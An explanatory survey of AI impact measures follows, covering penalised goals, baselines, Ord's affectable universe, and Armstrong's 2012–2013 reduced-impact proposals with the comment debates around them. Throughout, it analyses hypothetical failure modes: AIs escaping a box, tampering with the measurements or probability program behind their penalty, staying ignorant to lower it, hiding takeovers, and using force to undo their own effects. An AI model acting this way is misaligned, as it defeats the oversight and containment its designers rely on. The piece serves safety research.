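# Impact measures for AI agents and the treatment of distant and inaccessible regions

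## What an impact measure compares, and what it means for a region to be out of reach

An impact measure is a function that scores how much an AI agent's behaviour changes the world. Designers subtract the score from the agent's goal to give it a reason to choose the less disruptive of two ways to do its job. This is meant to stop a powerful agent from achieving a simple goal in a harmful way. "Filter the spam in this account" is a harmless goal for a weak program, but *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) points out that shutting down the entire internet would also satisfy it, and that killing a patient is one way to destroy every cancer cell in her body. Nobody knows how to list everything such an agent must leave alone, but a general penalty on change might make the list unnecessary.

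Any such penalty has to cover some part of the world, and it is not obvious how far it should extend. An agent in a kitchen exerts a very weak gravitational pull on the Moon. No signal from that kitchen will ever reach some galaxies, and there may be a cellar under the floor that the agent does not know about.

### The penalised goal

Armstrong and Levinstein, both then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, write the agent's full goal as

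U = u − μR

where u is the task (paperclips made, messages filtered), R is the penalty for impact, and μ is a number that sets how heavily the penalty weighs against the task. The agent acts to make U as large as it can.

The task score u needs a ceiling. Without one, a plan that converts a continent into paperclips could score enough u to outweigh any penalty R. *The mathematics of reduced impact* (Armstrong, 2012) gives the example of a paperclip maker whose u rises with every clip up to a thousand and then stays flat, while R has no ceiling. If u is rescaled so that a thousand clips score 1, and doing nothing scores 0 and carries no penalty, then no plan with μR above 1 can beat doing nothing, as a commenter noted beneath the post.

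Choosing μ is difficult. One could start with a μ so large that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the AI might stay idle through a million small reductions and then become dangerous at the next one, without ever being useful.

### Baseline, deviation measure and world model

To compute R, an agent compares the world with a baseline and uses a deviation measure to turn the difference into a number. Suppose a household robot goes out shopping and leaves the front door open, and the wind blows in and knocks over a vase. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses this example, which comes from Krakovna and colleagues. The baseline here is a house in which the robot stayed put, the door stayed shut and the vase still stands. A crude deviation measure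 might add a point for every object that differs between the two houses, so the door and the vase would add one point each, and the groceries the owner wanted would add more.

In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) name a third component, the world model, which is the agent's internal representation of what exists and how actions change it. The robot has to estimate R before it acts, so the estimate can be no more accurate than the model's forecast. If the model omits wind, the estimate includes a one-point penalty for the open door but none for the vase.

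Impact measures use several baselines, and the choice affects the agent's behaviour. Armstrong and Levinstein use the world in which nobody ever succeeded in turning the agent on. Later work mostly uses an inaction baseline, the world that would result if the agent did nothing from the start. Lindner and colleagues note that the two differ slightly, because a robot standing idle in the hall can still influence the household. A stepwise baseline compares, at each moment, acting now with doing nothing now. If it includes a forecast of delayed effects, the robot is penalised for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door afterwards does not reduce the penalty.

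### Why comparing whole worlds fails

Counting every particle that an action affects is not a useful way to measure its impact, because gravity alone lets even a trivial action affect very distant particles. According to Arbital's *Safe impact measure*, a page in an online reference work on AI alignment, a one-gram mass on Earth accelerates the Moon by roughly 4 × 10⁻³¹ metres per second squared, and every sneeze very slightly affects the atoms of distant galaxies. Armstrong's 2012 post makes the same point with a plant in his back garden. If it had been a different species, the atoms of the Sun would be in different positions within eight minutes, about the time light takes to get there.

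So an action affects every particle that its influence has time to reach. Any two actions taken at the same place and time therefore get the same score N, the number of those particles. Suppose a modest plan earns u = 0.90 and a plan that seizes every factory in the city earns u = 0.95. Their totals are 0.90 − μN and 0.95 − μN. The penalty doesn't change which plan ranks higher, so the agent chooses to seize the factories however large μ is.

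Designers could exempt doing nothing by making it the baseline, with R = 0, but all other actions would still get the same penalty. If μN is larger than the most the agent could gain in u by acting, the agent does nothing, and if it is smaller, the agent behaves as though it had no penalty. Lindner and colleagues describe much the same dilemma for any environment that is very sensitive to what the agent does.

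Measuring how far matter moves, instead of how many particles move, restores differences between actions but gives most of the weight to the heaviest objects. Naiff and Goel repeat the example of an AI whose actions leave the Earth slightly unbalanced, which over a billion years shifts the orbits of the planets by amounts the AI can estimate. Killing every human being would displace a trivial amount of mass by comparison.

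Comparing probabilities also fails. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine that the signal that turns the AI on runs through a wire with a tiny chance of interruption. For each exact possible world, the measure takes the absolute difference between the world's probability given that the signal arrives (X) and its probability given that the signal fails (¬X), then adds up these differences over all worlds. But every exact world either contains the running AI or does not, so one of the two probabilities is always zero. Since each set of probabilities sums to 1, the total difference is 2 whether the AI makes a single paperclip or paves the Earth with them. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, is infinite here because one distribution gives zero probability to worlds that are possible under the other.

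The later proposals avoid this problem by ignoring some of the differences between worlds. Coarse graining treats worlds as the same when they agree on a chosen list of variables. In *Impact Regularization*, Turner and Multicore describe two other approaches, which ignore where things are and consider what the agent can do. One protects reachability, which is how surely and how soon the agent can bring about a given state. The other protects attainable utility, which is how well the agent could do on other goals if it pursued them. The designer's choice of what to ignore also determines which parts of the universe the penalty covers, usually as a by-product.

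### How far an action can reach

An action cannot affect anything outside its future light cone, which is the set of all points in space and time that a signal sent now, at or below light speed, could reach. The Virgo cluster of galaxies is about 50 million light years away, so roughly the next 50 million years of its history fall outside the cone. If a penalty covers only the next hour, the relevant part of the cone extends one light hour from the agent.

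Space is expanding, and on the standard account the expansion is speeding up, so some galaxies recede too fast for any signal from Earth to reach them. The future light cone will therefore never include every place, as it eventually would if space were static. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that light leaving Earth today can never reach galaxies that are now more than 16.5 billion light years away. He calls everything within that distance the affectable universe and estimates that it holds about 20 billion galaxies. The observable universe has a radius of 46.4 billion light years, so the affectable universe makes up (16.5 / 46.4)³, or about 4.5%, of its volume. This matches Ord's statement that we could ever affect less than 5% of the galaxies we can now observe.

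The affectable sphere loses about three galaxies a year. In some 150 billion years it will hold only the Local Group, the 55 galaxies that gravity binds together with our own. By Ord's figures, galaxies more than about 14.4 billion light years away already recede faster than light, but those between 14.4 and 16.5 billion light years away remain affectable because a signal can cross into regions of space that are moving away. Ord also puts the limit for a round trip at light speed at 8.2 billion light years. Between that distance and the edge of the affectable sphere, an agent can cause things whose outcome nobody on Earth will ever learn, so a penalty on them would depend on forecasts that nobody here could check.

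All of these figures assume the standard cosmological model, ΛCDM, in which the dark energy behind the acceleration keeps a constant density. Ord describes what would change if the density were not constant, using w, the pressure of dark energy divided by its energy density. ΛCDM has w = −1. For values between −1 and −1/3, the expansion still accelerates and only a finite number of galaxies are ever affectable. For values between −1/3 and 0, there is no such limit, and a ray of light would pass arbitrarily many galaxies.

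Since Ord wrote, survey data have given contested signs that dark energy varies over time. *The Status of Single Scalar Field Dark Energy* (2026) puts the original evidence at up to 4.2σ (standard deviations from what a constant density would predict) when cosmologists combine galaxy, supernova and microwave-background data, but reports a preference of only about 2σ in the supernova set. *Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies* (2026) describes the evidence as "statistically non-negligible" and the favoured present-day w as above −1. So the 16.5 billion figure may well change. But the unaffectable region would vanish only if the acceleration stopped for good, which is a much stronger claim than that dark energy varies.

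### Three meanings of "inaccessible"

A region can be out of an agent's reach in at least three ways, and it may be out of reach in one way but not in another.

A region may be unaffectable, meaning that it lies outside the future light cone. The Hubble Space Telescope's Extreme Deep Field photograph includes protogalaxies up to 30 billion light years away. Astronomers can see them and an agent can model them, but nothing anyone does now will alter them. If R compares causal consequences, such places contribute nothing to it, because the agent makes no difference there. For simplicity, Armstrong and Levinstein compare ordinary conditional probabilities instead, and mention the causal alternative in a footnote. Under their approach, a distant galaxy contributes nothing only if learning that the AI is on provides no evidence about that galaxy.

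A region may instead be affectable but beyond what the agent can bring about with any of its own policies (rules that fix what it does in each situation). Photons from today's television broadcasts will travel towards the edge of the affectable universe, though they may be spread too thinly to detect. Spacecraft with a top speed of a tenth of light speed would get a tenth as far and, by Ord's reckoning, reach a thousandth as much matter. An agent with such spacecraft could therefore send a radio signal to a galaxy 10 billion light years away but could not rearrange it. This boundary depends on the agent's abilities, so a faster craft would move it outwards. Naiff and Goel's definition of reachability also depends on the agent's abilities. It takes the best result over all the policies open to the agent, so a state that none of them can produce scores zero, even if somebody else could produce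 it easily.

Finally, a region may be within reach but unobserved, or missing from the world model. Suppose that the household robot's map leaves out the cellar and the robot lets the kitchen sink overflow. The water runs down into the cellar, but the forecast penalty for the flood there is zero. Regions can also be reachable but unobserved on a cosmic scale. Ord notes that until the universe was about 4.1 billion years old, some galaxies were reachable but not yet observable.

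Gaps in an AI's model matter more because the model may later expand. Arbital's *Low impact* describes an AI that trains with a small causal model, in which each action connects to only a few things. A penalty on the number of things affected works well at this stage, and the AI looks careful. Later it adopts a better model, in which every action influences everything in its future light cone. Although the world and the penalty formula are unchanged, every action now gets the same score, so the penalty no longer constrains the AI. This may happen when the AI is too capable for anyone to shut down.

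Proposals often address only one of these meanings. Cutting off the penalty at the edge of the light cone does not address the flooded cellar. A reachability score can reflect that the agent can no longer bring about some state, but it depends on the same model and so misses whatever the model omits. Even the general formula that Lindner and colleagues use to cover most published proposals assumes that the contents of the environment's "state" have already been decided.

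Two questions remain. The first is whether a penalty should give distant regions less weight, and whether it should include regions the agent cannot affect. The second is how to define access in a form that an agent can compute. The agent has to use its world model to work out both its light cone, which is a matter of physics, and its own policies, and the model may be wrong about either.

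## Coarse descriptions of the world and the butterfly effect (2012)

The earliest proposal, Armstrong's *The mathematics of reduced impact*, applies its penalty to the whole world rather than to a bounded region. The AI describes the world coarsely, through a long list of measurements, so a distant place counts only if something on the list depends on it. The difficulty is that any action has countless tiny effects that spread outwards, and readers argued about these at length in the comments on the post.

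### The random event X

Armstrong begins with the point that people would most want to know the goal of a superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than any human. If the AI intends to tile the universe with smiley faces, that goal is the most important fact about the future, and the name of the next president hardly matters. People should learn little about the future from the goal of a low-impact AI, because the world should look much the same whether or not the AI exists.

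To compute this comparison, an AI needs a precise definition of "a world without the AI". Armstrong supplies one by splitting the AI in two. A "master" AI's only action is to write the source code S of a "disciple" AI, which will do the work. The code travels down a wire, where it is subject to a random event X. If X = 1, the code arrives intact and the disciple runs. If X = 0, the event erases the code and there is no disciple. The designers want X = 1 to be very likely so that the work gets done, but X = 0 has to remain possible because it serves as the baseline.

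Before settling on S, the master computes two probability distributions over future worlds. P(e,S,1) is the distribution if X = 1, and P(e,S,0) is the distribution if X = 0, where e is everything the master has observed so far. The penalty on S increases with the distance between the two distributions.

This replaces a vague question about a world with no AI in it with a question about one physical event. Armstrong admits that the master still needs a sound enough picture of the world to locate X. He also sets aside the long-term effect that a successful reduced-impact AI would have on society, which would be greatest for the first few runs. He suggests one possible remedy, which is to commit to running a million such experiments so that no single run matters much. The commenters later based their hardest case on an effect of this kind.

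### Twenty million questions

A direct comparison of the two distributions fails, as noted earlier, because no exact world is possible both with and without the disciple. Armstrong therefore takes a world with the disciple and a world without it that are otherwise alike, and puts both into one category W. The AI then computes

|P(e,S,1)(W) − P(e,S,0)(W)|

for each category. The guiding idea is that similar worlds should be similarly likely whether or not the disciple exists.

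Armstrong sorts worlds into categories using a list of measurements, a method he calls "twenty (million) questions". He suggests measuring the GDP of every country, the volume of sewage pumped through every city, ticket prices for travelling circuses, the pesticide used on strawberries and the number of funny cat pictures viewed each minute. Two worlds with nearly the same readings belong to the same category.

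Few of these quantities matter much in themselves. They are included because an AI that seized a large share of the world's resources would probably disturb some of them. Since the task is easy and its score is capped, a grand plan can gain the AI very little, and each extra measurement makes that gain less worth the risk. However, Armstrong concedes that the AI could in theory take over the cosmos while GDP and cat pictures stayed level. More plausibly, it could tamper with whatever reports those numbers to its master. The list might also group together worlds that people would find very different, or separate worlds that they would consider the same.

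Armstrong and Levinstein turned the idea into a formula in their paper, which is dated 2015 and went online in 2017. There X switches on the AI itself, and ¬X means that the signal failed. For any world w, they write V_w for the full list of readings in that world. Worlds with the same list form one cell, and the penalty is the largest change in the probability of any cell:

R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

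They want millions or even billions of variables. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables, and they note that it easily exceeds the number of particles in the reachable universe. About 270 yes-or-no variables would be enough to exceed it, since 2²⁷⁰ is roughly 2 × 10⁸¹ and the observable universe is usually estimated to contain some 10⁸⁰ atoms.

The variables must not depend too directly on X. The AI's own electricity consumption is unsuitable, but the whole county's consumption is suitable if the AI's share is lost in the noise. The variables can be defined roughly. For example, the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange could be defined as the signal on a particular wire. In a world with no stock exchange, the wire would carry noise or nothing, but the reading would still sort worlds into cells.

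Taking the maximum over cells can penalize a drastic change less than a small one. Suppose the list has a thousand independent variables with twenty possible readings each, and that without the AI each variable is equally likely to show any of ten of them. Every cell that can occur then has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. If the AI fixes one variable at one of its usual readings, the cells with that reading become ten times as likely, so R is 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. If the AI instead moves all thousand variables into the ten readings they would otherwise never show, and leaves them just as spread out, R is only 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, a ninth of the penalty for the small change. Adding up the differences over all cells gives 1.8 for the small change and 2 for the drastic one, which ranks them correctly but barely separates them. Armstrong and Levinstein do say that "softer" versions of the maximum could also work, so the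 formula is better read as a sketch than as a finished design.

### Why the list includes a moon of Jupiter

Armstrong and Levinstein's examples of variables are the air pressure in Dhaka, the average night-time brightness at the South Pole, the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and the rotational speed of Io, one of Jupiter's moons. They want the variables to be as broad and diverse as possible, but give no separate reason for including remote ones.

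A remote variable such as the rotation of Io is useful for two reasons. Almost nothing an AI must do to filter spam or make paperclips would change it measurably, so it doesn't penalise ordinary work. It is also very predictable. Its probability distribution, taken by itself, lies almost entirely in one narrow range of values, with or without the AI. A plan to dismantle Io for raw materials would move nearly all that probability elsewhere, and the AI would have to count this against the plan before carrying it out. By contrast, the air pressure in Dhaka a month from now is already so uncertain that a small disturbance barely changes its probabilities.

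Io's rotation is therefore a good check only on expansion into the solar system, since an AI could take control of every country on Earth without altering it. A long list of variables does not give absolute protection either. As Armstrong and Levinstein point out in a footnote, an AI that already controlled the world could set all the variables to whatever values it liked, so the penalty has to deter it before it starts taking control.

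### Subtracting estimates and estimating differences

The expression |P(e,S,1)(W) − P(e,S,0)(W)| has two readings, which give very different results in a chaotic world. The AI can estimate each probability separately and then subtract, or it can estimate how much the two actual futures will differ. Armstrong insists on separate estimates and uses the example of a hurricane to explain why.

Suppose a hurricane will strike one of 100 places, all equally likely. Running the disciple stirs the air a little, so the hurricane will probably strike a different place than it otherwise would have, but the master cannot predict which. If the master estimates the probabilities with and without the disciple separately, each place has a probability of 1/100 in both cases, so the penalty is 0. If the master estimates the difference between the actual futures, it treats the two strikes as unrelated, with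 only a 1% chance of hitting the same place. It is therefore 99% confident that the disciple changes where the hurricane strikes, and the penalty is close to its maximum.

Let A be 1 if some event happens in the world with the AI and 0 otherwise, and let B be the same for the world without the AI. Armstrong's reading uses |E[A] − E[B]|, the absolute difference between the averages of A and B. The alternative uses E|A − B|, the average of the absolute difference between A and B in each case. This is never smaller than the first measure, and it is much larger whenever the outcome is highly sensitive and hard to predict.

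Armstrong's reading removes most distant effects from the penalty without setting a boundary in space. If the AI can't foresee how its actions will rearrange the atoms of a far galaxy, those actions don't change its probabilities for that galaxy. Some tiny effects are predictable, such as the pull of a one-gram weight on the Moon, but the penalty also excludes these because they're too small to move any variable into another range of values.

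The tradeoff is that impact now depends on what the AI can predict. Armstrong and Levinstein welcome this because it helps to separate inadvertent effects from deliberate ones. They imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits, partly for that reason votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. The breakfast had a large effect, but they argue that it should not count as high impact, since all sorts of minor events could have swung such an election. They ask instead which changes the AI could have predicted. An AI that couldn't foresee the effect would give Alice the same chance of winning with either breakfast and incur no penalty. An AI that understood the voter perfectly would predict that serving apricots instead of biscuits raises her chance from 0 to 1, so the same breakfast would count as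 high impact.

### The dispute in the comments

Commenting on *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that a penalty of this kind would cause the behaviour Armstrong wanted to prevent. Every action disturbs the world in ways that grow. He argued that an AI penalised for those disturbances would deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel them and force the world back towards the course it would have taken without the AI. Weighting some measurements more heavily than others wouldn't help. He thought that a huge penalty over the whole world would obviously produce an AI that exerts a great deal of power.

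Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher whom Armstrong thanks for help with the post, shared the pessimism but disagreed with the argument. He was the commenter mentioned earlier who noted that when the task is worth at most 1, no plan with a penalty above 1 can beat doing nothing, including a plan to cancel butterfly effects with nanotechnology. Designers therefore need a penalty that is reliably above 1 for massive nanotechnology but well below 1 for some useful plan. Christiano didn't think this would be so hard if they had a coarse description of the world that the AI should barely affect.

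Yudkowsky replied that physics isn't stable enough for that. Even a transistor firing differently causes a tiny disturbance, whose effects spread and grow. If everything except an official "null action" incurs a huge penalty, the AI will always take the null action. It will then serve its other goals through whatever the definition of that action leaves open, such as the radiation from its circuits or the timing of its display.

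Christiano answered that the penalty concerns the AI's beliefs. Moving electrons may have large effects on the world, but the AI will assign much the same probability to any particular event whichever way the electrons go. He also defended the stronger claim that chaos often makes an influence undetectable to anyone. A chaotic system with plenty of random input settles into a stable distribution of outcomes, and changing one input doesn't disturb that distribution. He wrote that his actions today have no significant effect on the odds of a coin he flips tomorrow, even for an omniscient observer.

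Yudkowsky asked for something concrete and offered a story. Someone asks an Oracle AI, which only answers questions, whether a computer program ever halts. The Oracle answers yes. Seeing the answer makes the person sneeze, which prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The Oracle realises this, breaks out of its box and destroys Florida in the most hurricane-like way it can.

### The XOR argument

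Christiano thought the story gives the Oracle knowledge it couldn't have. He suggested thinking of the hurricane as the XOR of a million yes-or-no events, which depends on whether the number of yeses is odd or even. Changing any one event, including the sneeze, would then change whether the hurricane happens. But anyone who is unsure about the other events learns almost nothing about the hurricane from the sneeze.

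Christiano put this in words, and the size of the effect takes a few lines to derive. Let there be n independent events, and write each as +1 or −1, so that the product of all n is +1 if the hurricane happens and −1 if it does not. Let δ be the average value the AI expects for each event. A δ of 0 means that the event is a coin toss to the AI, and a δ of 1 means that the AI is certain of it. Because the events are independent, the expected product of the n − 1 events other than the sneeze is δⁿ⁻¹. If the sneeze contributes +1, the probability of a hurricane is (1 + δⁿ⁻¹)/2. If it contributes −1, the probability is (1 − δⁿ⁻¹)/2. So the sneeze shifts the probability by

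δⁿ⁻¹

With δ = 0.9, the AI is 95% sure of each event, and with n = 1,000, the shift is 0.9⁹⁹⁹, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶. No realistic penalty on a shift that small would lead an AI to attack Florida.

A commenter called wedrifid objected that in Yudkowsky's story, the sneeze prevents a hurricane that physics would otherwise produce, and quantum mechanics only weakens this from a certainty to a strong tendency. According to wedrifid, the "background probability" that Christiano relied on exists only in the mind of someone who doesn't know what will happen. Christiano replied that he intended this, because the penalty refers to what the AI believes when it decides which disciple to produce. He added that a deterministic universe would give the same result for any AI with limited computing power, because of Yao's XOR lemma, a theorem from complexity theory. Roughly, the lemma states that if one bit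 is somewhat hard to predict, the XOR of many such bits is almost impossible to predict.

They also disagreed about how much the AI would need to know. Christiano said that the sneeze is informative only to an AI with nearly perfect information about nearly all the other events, while wedrifid said that any information about each of them is enough. Both claims are compatible with the formula, because the shift is above zero whenever δ is above zero but stays tiny unless δ is extremely close to 1. With δ = 0.9999, the shift is about 0.90 for a thousand events and about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ for a million, so the AI's foresight has to improve in proportion to the number of events to keep the shift the same size.

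XOR is a favourable case for Christiano, though. He maintained that the argument survives as long as the hurricane is sensitive enough to many different inputs, but many outcomes people care about depend on their inputs differently. In an election, the votes add up. If 1,000 other voters each toss a coin, one more vote decides the result whenever they tie, which happens about 2.5% of the time, and with a million other voters it still happens about 0.08% of the time. An AI that knew how breakfast would affect one person's vote could therefore foresee a small shift in the probability of each result, even if it knew nothing about the other voters.

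Later work on weather gives Christiano some support. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, writes that the equations of fluid flow are deterministic, yet it seems that nobody can forecast beyond a fixed time horizon, however small the initial error. If so, better instruments and a cleverer AI would not extend the forecast indefinitely. The research group AI Impacts makes a similar point about pinball. If the ball bounces more than a few times before returning to the flippers, neither a human nor any AI can plan the next move. An AI subject to Palmer's limit could not connect one sneeze to one hurricane a season later.

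### Large effects that an AI can predict

In a second story, wedrifid describes a small cause that doesn't work through chaos. The Oracle again has to say whether a program halts, but this time the answer amounts to the proof of a theorem. The researchers don't yet know that the theorem will lead to a new understanding of a detail of applied physics, and then to a new technology for producing energy. The Oracle knows enough about people and economies to foresee that the world will change greatly. It also sees that silence may be worse, since the researchers would learn from a refusal how significant the answer is. It has to minimise its impact, and the story ends with an explosion.

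Yudkowsky congratulated wedrifid and said that a single predictable effect of this kind was enough to defeat the XOR argument. His own example would have been an answer that leads a researcher to break up with a partner, after which the Oracle goes to extreme lengths to reunite them.

The story also undermines Christiano's earlier point that the AI can always do nothing, because that point needs an option with no penalty and the story has none. Suppose that the answer is worth 1. Answering and leaving history alone carries a penalty of 5, for a total of −4. Staying silent is worth nothing and carries a penalty of 6, for a total of −6. Answering and then using force to steer the world back towards its old course carries a penalty of 3, for a total of −2. The AI therefore chooses force, although the penalty is well above the value of the answer. This is more likely when the baseline is a world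 in which the AI never ran, because people may react to an AI that is on but silent.

Armstrong and Levinstein accept that news of an AI's success could by itself make low impact impossible. It might affect the later development of AI, economic policy and even philosophy, in ways the AI can predict. One of their remedies is to exempt the AI's message, O, from the penalty. If the AI fails to run, another system sends a random message, and the comparison is between worlds that contain the same O, with and without the AI:

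R = max over w of |P(V_w | X, O) − P(V_w | ¬X, O)|

The theorem would then have the same effect on the world on both sides of the comparison, so the Oracle would have no reason to suppress it. But the penalty would no longer limit the message's effects, and Armstrong and Levinstein warn that it can still be very dangerous.

### Averaging over the box, or over everything far from Earth

Christiano's own remedy was to shrink the part of the world that the penalty covers. The AI sits in a well-insulated box, and a random event X decides whether its actions have any effect. To compare the worlds with X = 0 and X = 1, the AI averages over all possible states of the box's interior and looks only at the next hour outside. After thirty minutes, someone destroys everything in the box except a small memory register that holds the answer, which people read once the hour is over. The sneeze, the theorem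 and the broken relationship all come too late to incur a penalty, so the AI has no reason to prevent them.

Averaging over a region removes it from the comparison. It also makes more of the world look random, because a quantum event that leaves traces only inside the region looks like a coin toss from outside. Christiano asked wedrifid whether the XOR argument would seem truer if the AI averaged over more, "say everything far away from Earth", though he didn't think it mattered for the argument.

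If the comparison leaves out everything far from Earth, the AI can do as it likes there, unless the consequences reach Earth. A one-hour time limit already has much of this effect, since no influence can travel more than one light hour in that time. Io, which is about 33 to 54 light minutes from Earth, would only just remain within range. The next proposals, from 2013 onwards, worked out such regions of space and time in more detail.

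Christiano doubted that anyone could specify the region for an AI. He was sceptical about defining the inside of the box, the one-hour limit, and even the two possible worlds in which X turns out differently. He also did not claim that the arrangement was safe. The AI might choose its answer maliciously, or send out helpers that waited an hour before taking over the world, although they would struggle to leave the box without some predictable effect outside.

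Yudkowsky asked whether the proposal was just an AI that cares only about the next hour, has a limited output and gets blown up afterwards. As far as he could see, the impact measure contributed none of the safety. Christiano answered that an AI with an hour to maximise its chance of a reward might break out and kill everyone to get it, and that the penalty would discourage this. He called it a formal version of "stay in the box", and had already said that good hardware containment would bring similar gains. So even if his defence succeeds, it covers only a confined AI, whereas Armstrong wanted a penalty that would let an AI work in an open factory.

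### When the AI's model improves

Yudkowsky returned to the problem in Arbital's *Low impact*, which considers a penalty equal to the expected distance between the outcome of a plan and the outcome of doing nothing. This is the average gap, E|A − B|, that Armstrong had advised against, and chaos quickly drives it to its maximum. Arbital describes the resulting attitude as permissiveness. If the AI is going to disturb the weather anyway, it may as well cause a hurricane where it wants one, or destroy a target with lightning.

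In the example of the 100 places, one plan might make paperclips and move the hurricane somewhere unknown, while another steers it onto a chosen city. Under the average gap, both plans get the same penalty because each has a 99% chance of changing where the hurricane strikes. Under Armstrong's reading, the paperclip plan scores 0, while the steering plan raises the probability that the hurricane strikes the chosen city from 0.01 to 1, a difference of 0.99.

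Armstrong's reading is therefore better for an AI that can't predict the weather, but its advantage shrinks as prediction improves. For a perfect forecaster, every probability is 0 or 1, and the gap between the averages equals the average gap. Every action would then visibly change a great many things, and the penalty would reach its maximum for every action. Arbital's warning about an AI that becomes too intelligent to shut down before its penalty saturates applies here too, although the penalty may approach its maximum more gradually. If Palmer is right about the weather, no AI will ever predict hurricanes that well. Markets, scientific discoveries and individual people may have no such fixed limit on how far ahead they can be predicted.

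An AI with foresight also has a motive to make the world easier to control. In one example from Arbital, an AI that is painting cars quietly installs a weather-control system so that its later actions won't disturb the weather again. In another, an AI spreads across galaxies to keep nearly everything on the course it would have taken had the AI done nothing.

According to Arbital, counting only foreseeable effects seems to confuse what the AI knows with what is the case. The page gives the example of an AI that might be allowed to release poison into the environment as long as it doesn't know who will be hurt. A good list of variables can partly answer this objection. Suppose the poison will kill ten of a town's 10,000 residents. Each resident's risk of death rises by only 0.1 percentage points, so variables that track named individuals would hardly change. But the AI knows that about ten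 people will die, so a variable for the number of deaths in the town would almost certainly change. No list helps if the AI doesn't know that the substance is poisonous.

A penalty on foreseeable effects may reward ignorance. As long as what the AI learns doesn't depend on X, new information can raise but not lower the expected gap between its two estimates. An AI that makes many decisions could therefore reduce its future penalties by not investigating what its actions do. Armstrong's master avoids this problem because it decides only once, but the penalty doesn't apply to the disciple, which acts in the world.

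Armstrong and Levinstein also worry that a capable AI might modify the program that produces its probabilities, since the penalty depends on that program's output. They would expect an AI committed to low impact to build successors with the same commitment, but they do not find this fully reassuring. If the designers carelessly define the program's output as whatever a particular piece of hardware produces, the AI can change its penalty by changing the hardware.

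## Measuring impact only in a chosen region of spacetime (2013 to 2017)

Christiano wanted the comparison to stop after an hour. A year later, *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* (Armstrong, 2013) proposed nearly the opposite, a comparison that starts only once the AI has finished its work. Armstrong marks off a region of spacetime, F, and penalises the AI only for changes inside it.

The AI works in a box full of machinery and other tools. After one hour, an antimatter bomb destroys everything in the box, including any paperclips. A large cloud of antimatter gas surrounds the box and moves chaotically, so that small differences inside leave no usable trace outside. Armstrong assumes that the AI could easily get out despite the gas and spread across the universe, so the design works only if the AI has no reason to leave.

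As in the 2012 scheme, a master AI writes code for a disciple, and a random event X decides whether the code gets through. X now happens thirty minutes after the start, and the code is as likely to get through as not. Nobody watches the process or receives the paperclip. Armstrong postponed the problem of extracting useful work because he first wanted to know whether the definition of impact was sound.

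### Three ways to draw the region

Let O be the point in space and time at which the experiment begins. One version of F includes everything that happens at least two hours after O, measured in the frame of reference in which the box starts at rest. Because this boundary is a single moment across all of space, F contains the future of Earth and also of galaxies that no signal from the box will ever reach. Those galaxies add nothing to the measured impact by themselves, because the outcome of X is no evidence about them.

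A boundary of this kind depends on how the box is moving, since observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events are simultaneous. If the box moved at walking pace, the boundary in the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, would shift by about four days. This hardly affects the penalty, because at such speeds the disagreement is large only for events that the box cannot influence.

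Armstrong's second version needs no choice of frame. F contains every point that something could reach from O along a geodesic, the path of a freely moving object, with more than two hours of proper time, the time that a clock carried along the path would record. In flat space, a point r light hours away enters F when the number of hours since O, t, satisfies

t² − r² > 4

Next to the box, F begins after two hours. At Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, it begins about a fifth of a second after the first light from the box could arrive. F lies wholly inside the future light cone, so it excludes regions that the disciple cannot affect. It also excludes a thin layer just inside the edge of the cone, but any light from the disciple eventually passes through that layer into F. A flash sent after thirty minutes enters F when it is 3.75 light hours away, slightly less than the distance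 to Neptune.

Finally, Armstrong allows F to be everything in the universe except the box and the cloud while the experiment is running. This adds the past, which X cannot change, and the rest of the world during the experiment. Suppose the disciple took over a town's power supply for twenty minutes and then put everything back. Neither two-hour version would penalize this if no trace lasted, but this version would.

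To locate F, the AI has to understand relativity and connect the terms in the definition to the actual box. It also has to keep that connection when it replaces its model of the world with a better one, a problem alignment researchers call an ontology crisis. Armstrong assumes that the AI obeys the laws of physics as we understand them. If it learned to send signals faster than light, the proper-time version would miss any effects those signals had outside the cone.

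### What the penalty leaves out

For a possible world w, wF is the part of w that lies inside F. The penalty compares the probability of wF with and without the disciple:

R(w) = |P(wF | X=1) − P(wF | X=0)|

The AI adds up these differences over all worlds, using some reasonable weights. Worlds with different pasts but the same contents of F count as the same, which avoids the earlier problem with comparing exact worlds. The disciple lies outside F, and if the bomb and the gas remove its traces, the same wF can occur whether or not it ran.

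R does not measure anything outside F, or how much the world inside F changes. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, suspected that a secret takeover would score lower than an open one, which would give the AI a reason to hide what it had done. Armstrong answered that R depends on whether the AI itself expects a different future. The AI can distinguish a world it has conquered from an untouched one equally firmly whether the takeover was secret or open. If all worlds have equal weight, both takeovers score close to the maximum of 2, but so does a single bolt that the AI knows will survive the blast and land where there would otherwise be no bolt.

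Overestimating how well the gas stops the master from tracing anything through it is a safe mistake. Armstrong scores the task 1 if the disciple makes at least one paperclip and 0 otherwise. If the master can't trace anything through the gas, a disciple that makes one paperclip scores 1 with no penalty. If the master is cleverer than its designers expected and can trace a little, the penalty rises, and at worst the master writes no code.

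A commenter called Manfred identified a more dangerous mistake. A simple comparison of probabilities gives a low score to a small chance of a huge impact. If a plan has a 1% chance of ending in a takeover and otherwise changes nothing, 0.01 of the probability moves from ordinary futures to conquered ones, so R is 0.02. Suppose a careful disciple has a 97% chance of making its paperclip and no penalty, while a reckless one has a 99.5% chance but carries that 1% risk. After subtracting R, their totals are 0.97 and 0.975, so the master chooses the reckless one. A heavier weight on R would reverse this choice, but it would also increase the penalty for every trivial trace.

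### A slice of the future, fifty years on

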